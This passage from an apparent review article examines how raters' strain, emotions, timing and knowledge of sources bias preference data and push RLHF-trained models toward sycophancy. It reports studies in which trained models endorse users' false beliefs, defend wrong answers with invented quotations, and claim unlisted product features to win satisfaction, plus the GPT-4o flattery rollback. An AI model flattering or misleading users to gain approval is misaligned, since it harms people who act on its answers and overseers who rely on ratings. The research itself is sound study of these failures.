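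They describe two ways this could happen. A worker might label violent material for a safety filter and still be strained when comparing chatbot answers later, in which case ratings should depend on the worker's earlier assignments. Or the comparisons themselves might involve abuse, self-harm or other distressing subjects, in which case ratings should drift during a session as distressing conversations accumulate.

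Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, which for groups of n people is 1 + (n - 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how alike the judgments within a group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). For groups of 200 raters with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ among preference raters, so these numbers are only illustrative.

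This clustering makes the tilt harder to detect, although the average tilt is still f × d. If each rater supplies one label, the typical chance error is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters. With 48 it is 7.2 points, which is enough to hide a tilt of 3 points. The usual quality checks may also miss the tilt. Raters who share it agree with one another, so their agreement looks like reliability. A developer who tests a reward model on new labels from the same workforce will score it higher for predicting the tilt.

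Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run on public models. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: grief and trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline safety cases such as hints of suicidal thoughts. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early validation appears and the ratio of validation to suggestions of advice or outside help. If strained raters shaped the model, these features should be strong on the distressing prompts and near normal on the neutral ones, whereas a general push for warmth should strengthen them on all prompts.

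That contrast does little to distinguish between possible causes, since a developer could deliberately train a model to comfort the grieving and answer factual questions briefly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list intentional design among the alternative explanations and say that the audit cannot identify the cause. Researchers would need records of raters' assignments over time, which companies keep private, or experiments that vary working conditions to identify it.

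The papers reviewed here present no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference labels. The closest evidence is about attention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where those two produced more long runs. This looks like inattentive labeling, but the three were not comparing AI answers, and the study did not measure distress.

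### When optimization amplifies sycophancy

A preference for agreement need not make every trained model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, such as the parent's belief that boiling has made the well water safe. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the answer's score from the reward model. In the notation used above, ideal training changes the share of agreeing answers to a question by:

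Cov(A, e^(r/λ)) / E[e^(r/λ)]

E is the average over answers that the starting model would write. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers that agree with the user tend to have larger values of e^(r/λ) than answers that correct the user. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the parent 30% of the time, all agreeing answers score 0.12 higher than all correcting ones, and λ is again 0.1. Training raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 59%. Training adds little sycophancy if the starting model almost always corrects the mistake. With the same scores and λ, a starting share of 1% would rise to only 3%.

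When λ is large, training changes the model only slightly, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. With a weaker penalty, a few high-scoring agreeing answers can raise sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1.0, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.8 and the other 10%, which are unusually well written, score 1.5. Agreeing answers then average 0.87. Training with λ at 1 makes agreeing answers rarer, but training with λ at 0.1 makes them much more common, because e^(r/λ) gives the high-scoring ones far more weight.

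Shapira and colleagues then trace the score gap back to raters. The gap can come only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and strong preferences affect it more than mild ones. For example, agreeing answers might win nine such comparisons by 55% to 45% but lose the tenth by 95% to 5%. Raters favored agreement in nine of the ten, but the average log-odds of choosing agreement is about -0.11, so a reward model that fits the choices well would score correction higher on average.

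To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

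They next tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimization, using best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. The reward model's overall effect on sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of questions.

The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so it predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it cannot show whether raters caused the gaps. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are important, the bias should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer,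 as on Chatbot Arena or with a thumbs-up button. The researchers have not tested this.

### What preference data rewarded in 2023

The best-known evidence on raters' labels comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Using these comparisons, a regression correctly predicted which answer the rater had chosen in 71.3% of new pairs, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

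With other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful answers, and truthfulness conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found similarly small preferences in their newer analysis, and they point out that the conflict may matter even if most users in the data are right. A reward model trained on raters' approval of agreement with many correct claims may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. They also found no consistent tendency for raters to be stricter when more was at stake. From low-stakes to high-stakes questions, the more agreeable answer's lead grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points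 in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its 2023 assistant. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception. The reward model rated a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The difference in detail may account for much of that result, because the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions grew harder.

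Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. With best-of-N sampling, responses became less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, such repetition became more common, as did praise for writing that the user claimed to like. The model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

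### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model with RLHF affects raters' accuracy. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The work came from small language models before and after RLHF, and the raters did not know which was which. They decided whether each answer was correct and earned more for being right, so the study measured credibility judgments rather than liking.

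The researchers used two reward models for the passages, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they used an automatic reward for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
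|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the answers more often, although the answers hardly became more accurate. Each question had only two possible answers, so evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented quotations, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Hosking and colleagues had earlier found preliminary signs that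 training on human feedback also made models disproportionately more assertive.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the training passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward models had not seen the passages at all. Because the language model often could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize one, training could reward only persuasiveness.

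Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but it may not explain everything about the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions.

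Wen's team defended the design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is somewhat persuasive for the question about the well, where a rater who never opens a health agency's page has little besides the answer to judge by. But the original paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF, and most developers would try to avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained this way, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has the same effect.

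### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest case in a widely used product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

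OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

This could happen even if each signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.16 lower. If the two signals have equal weight, it is 0.05 higher, and further training pushes the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

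Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well. Their response was much the same kind of evidence as the thumbs ratings in the training data, so it could not reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing. According to an earlier statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

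The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer training data. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. After the rollback, the company said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when users' ratings were good.

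A sycophancy test may not be enough to show whether a model has learned from biased ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained models to get good feedback from users, then gave them two of the standard tests devised by Sharma and colleagues, and the scores barely changed.

### Separating the raters from the rest of training

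A model can be sycophantic even if its preference labels are good. The reward model may fit them poorly, the optimizer may exploit the reward model's errors, or the model may have been sycophantic before anyone collected preferences. The cleanest way to distinguish these causes is to change one stage while holding the others fixed, as recent studies have begun to do.

Some of the error comes from the reward model itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how strongly certain surface features were linked to human choices and to the choices of models trained on preference data. The trained models often relied on the features more than people did. A reward model's biases also depend on the model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma kept different biases even when the researchers controlled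 the source and amount of preference data.

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) suggests that bias comes from the labels instead. The models in that study had conflicting biases about words for ethnic groups before preference training, but all had similar ones afterward. The two results are compatible if preference data override some inherited biases and leave others unchanged. However, neither study measured a bias toward warmth or fluent writing.

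Replacing human raters with AI systems does not remove the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma chose between answers under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to its choices rewarded sycophancy anyway. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose grading instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasis produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

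A rater with no false beliefs about an answer could still contribute to a less accurate model by rewarding kindness for its own sake. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained language models to write more warmly, and the models' rate of wrong answers rose by about 7.6 percentage points, or about 11 when the prompt included the user's own belief. The researchers did not train on raters' choices, but training on ratings that reward kindness may have a similar side effect.

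Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to blaming raters in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The key comparison is between each model's sycophancy rate at the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and its rate after preference training.

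| Test | SmolLM3, before and after | OLMo 3, before and after | Tülu 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4%, 48.0% | 60.5%, 63.8% | 50.9%, 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8%, 91.8% | 79.6%, 81.8% | 84.8%, 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6%, 74.2% | 83.9%, 87.9% | 74.5%, 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. A later stage of OLMo 3's training added 11.7 points on the opinion test, more than any preference stage did, although it used rewards that a program can check and no new preference labels. Similarly, the earlier paper *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that an open model called Starling was only marginally more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

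But Yang and colleagues also found some bias in the preference data. They measured how strongly each answer activated a pattern inside the model that is linked to sycophancy. The chosen answers activated it more than the rejected ones in all three families, but this bias added little to the models' sycophancy, which was already high.

Their study provides less evidence about human raters than its title implies, because GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the new comparisons in Tülu 3's preference data. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had themselves been trained on preferences, so human raters' biases could have entered earlier and less visibly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace that influence because the companies behind the larger models do not publish their training data.

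## Pauses, deliberation and delayed feedback

Developers could try to keep biased ratings out of the training data by slowing raters down. Suppose a parent has just read the warm answer about boiling well water. The developer could impose a cooling period by locking the rating buttons for 30 seconds. It could also ask the parent to think again about the claim, or to set aside the relief that the answer brought. Or it could ask for the rating a week later, when a laboratory has tested the boiled water.

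These requests have different effects. Waiting gives a feeling time to fade, but the parent may not think about the answer in the meantime. Thinking again helps if the parent knows something relevant about nitrate. A parent who sets the relief aside may be calm but still wrong. The laboratory result supplies the missing fact, and would be just as useful if it arrived after ten seconds. An experiment that combines two of these changes cannot show which one worked.

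### Waiting to rate and waiting for an answer

No study reviewed here made people wait between reading an AI answer and rating it. The case for such a wait is therefore an inference from the fact that emotional reactions rise quickly and then fade. The case is weaker for moods, which can last for hours, and for fluent wording, which is still on the screen when the wait ends.

A cooling period would also cost money. If a comparison normally takes two minutes, a 30-second wait makes it 25% longer, so the same wages buy 20% fewer labels. The wait could still be worth the money if it reduced a bias that many raters share, because collecting more labels doesn't remove such a bias.

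In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied a different wait, the one between the question and the answer. They had 240 people work on writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, whose answers began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then unfolded at the same speed for everyone. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. People tended to take the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although long waits frustrated some of them or made them doubt its reliability.

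*Slow response times undermine trust* (2020) describes experiments in which people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. People think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they give it no credit for apparent effort.

The largest study of delivery and votes comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In March 2026, the site began reusing some answers. When a model had already answered a visitor's opening question, the site randomly either showed the stored answer almost at once or had the model write a new one, which appeared gradually. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had appeared both ways. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete and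 more often superficial or incorrect.

The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent and reliable. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the opposite result. People may give credit for work they can see, or they may follow a text more closely as it unfolds and skim one that appears all at once. The votes cannot show which is right. If skimming is the cause, developers might gain more from getting raters to read carefully than from making them wait afterward.

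Among answers that appeared gradually, longer waits brought no detectable advantage. Chen and colleagues used delays caused by congestion in 324,029 conversations to rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. But each doubling of the first wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. The study measured which answers people preferred but didn't test whether they preferred accurate ones. It shows that delivery alone can skew preference data, so a developer who mixes stored and fresh answers may mistake a difference in timing for one in quality.

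### A forced wait before AI advice

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, suggested that slow responses might suit important decisions, such as whether to grant parole. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, included a slow response in an experiment on bad advice. They showed 199 people on Mechanical Turk photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested and explained replacements. It correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

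In some versions of the task, people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. In others, they first had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, click a button to see the suggestion, or make their own choice, which they could then revise after seeing the suggestion. Another version had no AI. Each participant tried two versions.

| Outcome | Suggestion shown immediately | Obstacle before or around the suggestion | No AI |
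|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |

The obstacles helped people resist bad advice but did not make them more accurate overall, because most of the advice was good and they now rejected some of that too. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where it was right. People still became more discerning, as the gap between following good advice and following bad advice widened from about 8 percentage points to 19.

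It is unclear how much the wait itself contributed. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, and Buçinca and colleagues did not design the study to separate them. The 30-second wait also came before people saw the AI's advice. The researchers expected participants to use that time to form their own answer, which they could then compare with the AI's. A rater in a cooling period has already read the AI's answer, so they can't form their own before seeing it.

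On average, the obstacles inconvenienced users only modestly. Participants rated the system's complexity 2.95 out of 5 with an obstacle and 2.64 without one. They found the task no harder. They trusted and liked the system less, but those differences could have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, though, people tended to do best with the versions they trusted and liked least. A developer who chooses a rating tool by asking raters which one they enjoy could therefore choose the wrong one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

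Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the group that enjoyed it more chose the best replacement in 11% of cases with an obstacle, compared with 2% without one. In the other group, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. Both groups got better at finding the ingredient to remove.

### Fast answers and second thoughts

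A study of news headlines provides cleaner evidence about deliberation. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked 1,012 people on Mechanical Turk whether each of 16 political headlines, half of them false, accurately described a real event. Some participants answered once, with no time limit. The others answered every headline twice. They first had seven seconds to answer, about the time it takes to read a headline, while keeping a pattern of five dots in mind. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and no dots to remember.

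After reconsidering, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones, so they were better at telling true from false. The statistical model's coefficients imply that reconsidering cut the odds of believing a false headline by about a third. For example, if 30% of people believed a false headline at first, about 23% would still believe it afterward.

Bago and colleagues tested a theory that people use reasoning to defend their political loyalties. If the theory were right, reconsidering their answers should have made participants more partisan. Participants favored headlines that suited their politics, but by the same amount before and after reconsidering.

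People seem to have stuck partly to their fast answers when they reconsidered them. In a test with politically neutral headlines, involving another 623 people, the researchers compared fast and reconsidered answers with those of people who answered only once. Fast answers were less discerning by 0.61 on the model's log-odds scale, and reconsidered answers by 0.23. In the main experiment, reconsidered answers showed a similar shortfall for headlines that went against a participant's politics, but not for those that suited it. If raters also stick to their first answers, a pause should help more before they enter any score than as a chance to revise one.

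The experiment shows that people judge worse when they have to hurry while holding other information in memory. Participants with no time limit set their own pace, so the experiment does not show whether making people take longer than they want to would improve their judgment. Martel and colleagues found that people told to rely on reason judged no better than people given no such instruction.

More time seems most useful to raters who already have the relevant knowledge or can use the time to look it up. Many of the false headlines were so implausible that a moment's thought could expose them, but a rater who knows nothing about nitrate could think for a long time without learning whether boiling removes it. In the passage task run by Wen and colleagues, evaluators used all their time and still accepted most of the model's wrong answers after RLHF.

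### Trying to feel less

Reducing a rater's emotion might also help them think clearly. *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news* (Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2022) first tested whether emotional reactions were associated with mistakes. In the study, 998 people judged 16 political headlines and picked emojis for what they had felt while reading each one: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or none of these.

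Participants reported at least one emotion for 69% of headlines, and about as often for true headlines as for false ones. They were more likely to believe a headline when they reported an emotion. The difference was larger for false headlines, so emotional reactions were associated with poorer discernment. The exception was anger at headlines that went against the reader's politics, which was associated with better discernment. This is consistent with the Austrian study, in which readers were angry at false news because they had recognized it as false.

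The general pattern also appeared in Nigeria. In *Happiness and surprise are associated with worse truth discernment of COVID-19 headlines* (2021), people believed headlines more when they felt any emotion. Happiness and surprise in particular were associated with believing false headlines over true ones.

These correlations do not show that emotion caused the mistakes, since belief can also cause emotion. Bago and colleagues also point out that people already believed most true headlines, which left less room for emotion to raise that belief. Emotion could therefore appear to reduce discernment even if it made people equally more inclined to believe true and false headlines.

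The researchers therefore tried to change people's emotions in an experiment with 1,007 participants. They told one group to suppress their feelings by hiding every outward sign of them, and another to reappraise what they read by taking a detached attitude, so that they would feel less. A control group received neither instruction. The planned comparison showed no clear improvement in discernment, though an unplanned one suggested that suppression might help a little.

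Bago and colleagues followed up that hint in two much larger experiments, of 3,001 and 3,032 people. The second used newer headlines chosen to provoke strong feelings, and repeated the suppression instruction above every headline. Suppression made no significant difference to discernment in either experiment, or when the researchers pooled all 6,702 people in the suppression and control groups.

This is good evidence that telling raters to suppress their feelings would not help them judge headlines. It is weaker evidence on whether calmer people judge better. A participant alone at a computer could follow the suppression instruction by keeping a straight face, and the researchers did not check whether anyone felt less. Participants given the reappraisal instruction were asked to feel less, but there were only 338 of them, all in one experiment.

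In the emoji study, half of the participants reported their feelings before judging a headline's accuracy, and half did so afterward. Those who reported feelings first named an emotion for 73% of headlines, compared with 66% for the others, which suggests that feelings had begun to fade within moments. But the order did not significantly affect judgments of accuracy. The study therefore gives no sign that a few extra seconds of cooling off help, though it was not a clean test of waiting because naming a feeling might itself change a judgment.

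### Doubts can fade too

A long delay can also make people more receptive to a message they had reason to distrust. They may discount it at first but find it more persuasive later, because they remember the message and forget the reason, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong initial impression. The growth was greater among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message, so careful raters might be especially susceptible.

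Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters*, looked for a sleeper effect in emotional language. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes their five experiments, which had Chinese participants. In one, 503 people rated how much they believed headlines about health during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some saw a plain headline, such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain," and others saw the same headline with "Shocking!" in front of it.

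The sensational openings lowered belief in the headlines at first, as emotional wording did in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues. Fifty-four days later, participants rated the headlines again without the openings, and belief in the headlines that originally had them had risen. The same thing happened after two weeks in an experiment with general health headlines. According to Petrova, the initial drop and the later rise were both medium-sized.

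Part of such a rebound could come from removing the word "Shocking!" before the second rating. Zhou and colleagues addressed this in another experiment by reminding some participants of the original sensational headline, but belief still rebounded. These participants had not simply forgotten the reason for their doubt, although it may no longer have influenced them much. Reading a full article did not prevent the rebound, and in the last experiment the rebound extended to related claims that the headline had not mentioned.

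All the headlines were true because the researchers did not want to plant false beliefs. The rebound therefore brought participants closer to the truth, and a developer who had collected ratings after two weeks would have got more accurate ones. Zhou and colleagues expect the same effect with false headlines but did not test any.

These results are a reason for caution about surveys that ask users weeks later whether a chatbot's advice was sound. A user who noticed at the time that an answer was oddly lurid might by then remember only its claim. The results have little bearing on a pause of a minute or two, because the user can still see the answer and its tone. They also concern wording that makes readers suspicious, whereas the warm answer about the well is more likely to make readers less wary.

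### Rating after the outcome is known

Delaying a rating can be worthwhile if the rater learns relevant facts in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic. They propose hindsight feedback, in which the rater sees the consequences of taking the advice before rating it. Because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, they use a language model to simulate the outcomes.

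Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had three options and one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of features and prices, but the customer could not see the features and had to rely on the chatbot. Sometimes the table left a feature unspecified, so the chatbot could invent one.

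The researchers scored the usefulness of the result separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored -1. A purchase that met the requirement scored:

usefulness = lowest price among the suitable options / price paid

In one example, televisions A and C had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Television B cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 0.77 (1,438 / 1,860). A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice. The customer bought B, which scored -1. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

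No human ratings went into the training. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, talked to the chatbots of two competing stores, made its purchases and chose the store whose service it preferred. For hindsight feedback, it made that choice after learning whether the item it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each of the three tasks and used them to train smaller models. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while usefulness fell. The shopping task gave these results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from -1 to 1:

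| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, although most of them had bought the wrong thing. Hindsight feedback made the advice useful on balance but lowered satisfaction considerably, from 0.97 to 0.41, or from about 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same conflict between satisfaction and usefulness under immediate feedback, and hindsight feedback again made the advice more useful.

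The effects extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower scores are better, the original Llama-3-8B scored 68.5%. Training on the shopping task raised the score to 70.0% with immediate feedback and lowered it to 66.7% with hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues also worked out how much of the future a rater needs to see. In their model, the value of advice is the sum of the rewards at every later step, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. A rater who sees N steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two pieces of advice by at most:

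γ^(N+1) × R / (1 - γ)

R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards at one step. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the maximum error is 9 with no steps of hindsight, 3.1 with 10 steps and 0.05 with 50. In this formula, waiting reduces the maximum error only if the rater sees more outcomes in the meantime.

The team then tested two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. 200 people shopped in 10 scenarios, half with each chatbot. They asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which Liang and colleagues used to measure regret.

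| Outcome | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buyers rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one was misleading many of them. Once they learned the outcome, their satisfaction with that chatbot fell by more than a point. A long wait could not have caused the change, because the whole session took a median of 4 minutes and 54 seconds. The buyers had learned a fact they could not have worked out themselves, and a cooling period before the first rating would not have revealed it.

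A fuller test would have included buyers who gave a second rating after the same interval without learning anything new. The participants who bought nothing were close to such a comparison group because they also learned nothing new, but Liang and colleagues did not report their ratings separately.

The human study also did not test whether people's hindsight ratings make good training data, because the ratings used in training came from a language model. To support this substitution, the researchers asked 30 people to compare the two stores in each of 10 scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a perfect score would occur about one time in ten even if the true rate of agreement were 80%.

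A chatbot can also exploit gaps in hindsight feedback. In one case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $770 model had them, but the chatbot mentioned only a $950 model. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement, but this feedback didn't reveal the cheaper option. Complete information about the options would have exposed the omission, but real customers seldom get it.

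The question about the well would be harder still. Nitrate has no taste, so a parent who followed the warm answer might see a healthy baby for weeks and sincerely give the answer a thumbs-up. A laboratory test of the boiled water would show that the nitrate was still there. A simulated outcome would show this only if the model that produced it accounted for the fact that boiling leaves nitrate behind. Liang and colleagues found that simulation still helped when a smaller, less accurate model produced the outcomes, with usefulness of 0.12 instead of 0.18. But they were simulating purchases, where a table of features determined what was true. If the simulator made the same mistake as the warm answer, the rater would read that the water was safe.

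## Hiding the source from raters

A rater who knows where an answer came from may form an opinion of it before reading it. Suppose the warm answer about well water appears under the name of a company's newest model, and the plain one under the name of a model from two years ago. A rater who can't check the claim about nitrate may decide that the newer model is probably right. Source blinding, which means hiding from raters who or what produced an answer, keeps them from relying on the name. Removing it adds no time to the task.

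### Two kinds of blinding

A developer can hide whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, or which AI system wrote it. The two methods remove different expectations. Some people expect AI text to be unoriginal or full of invented facts, while a model's name may remind raters of a company, a leaderboard or a colleague's recommendation.

An expectation distorts a comparison only if it favors one answer over the other. The Bradley-Terry formula shows this if each answer's score includes a boost, b, from its label:

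P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A - r_B + b_A - b_B)

If raters know that the same chatbot wrote both answers, that knowledge shifts both ratings equally, so the effects cancel out. A general dislike of AI therefore does little to distort comparisons between two AI answers, but it can distort comparisons between a chatbot and a human expert. Showing model names can distort comparisons between different companies' models, or between a company's new model and its old one. When a user rates a single answer with a thumbs-up button, there is no second answer to cancel out the bias.

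### Swapping the labels

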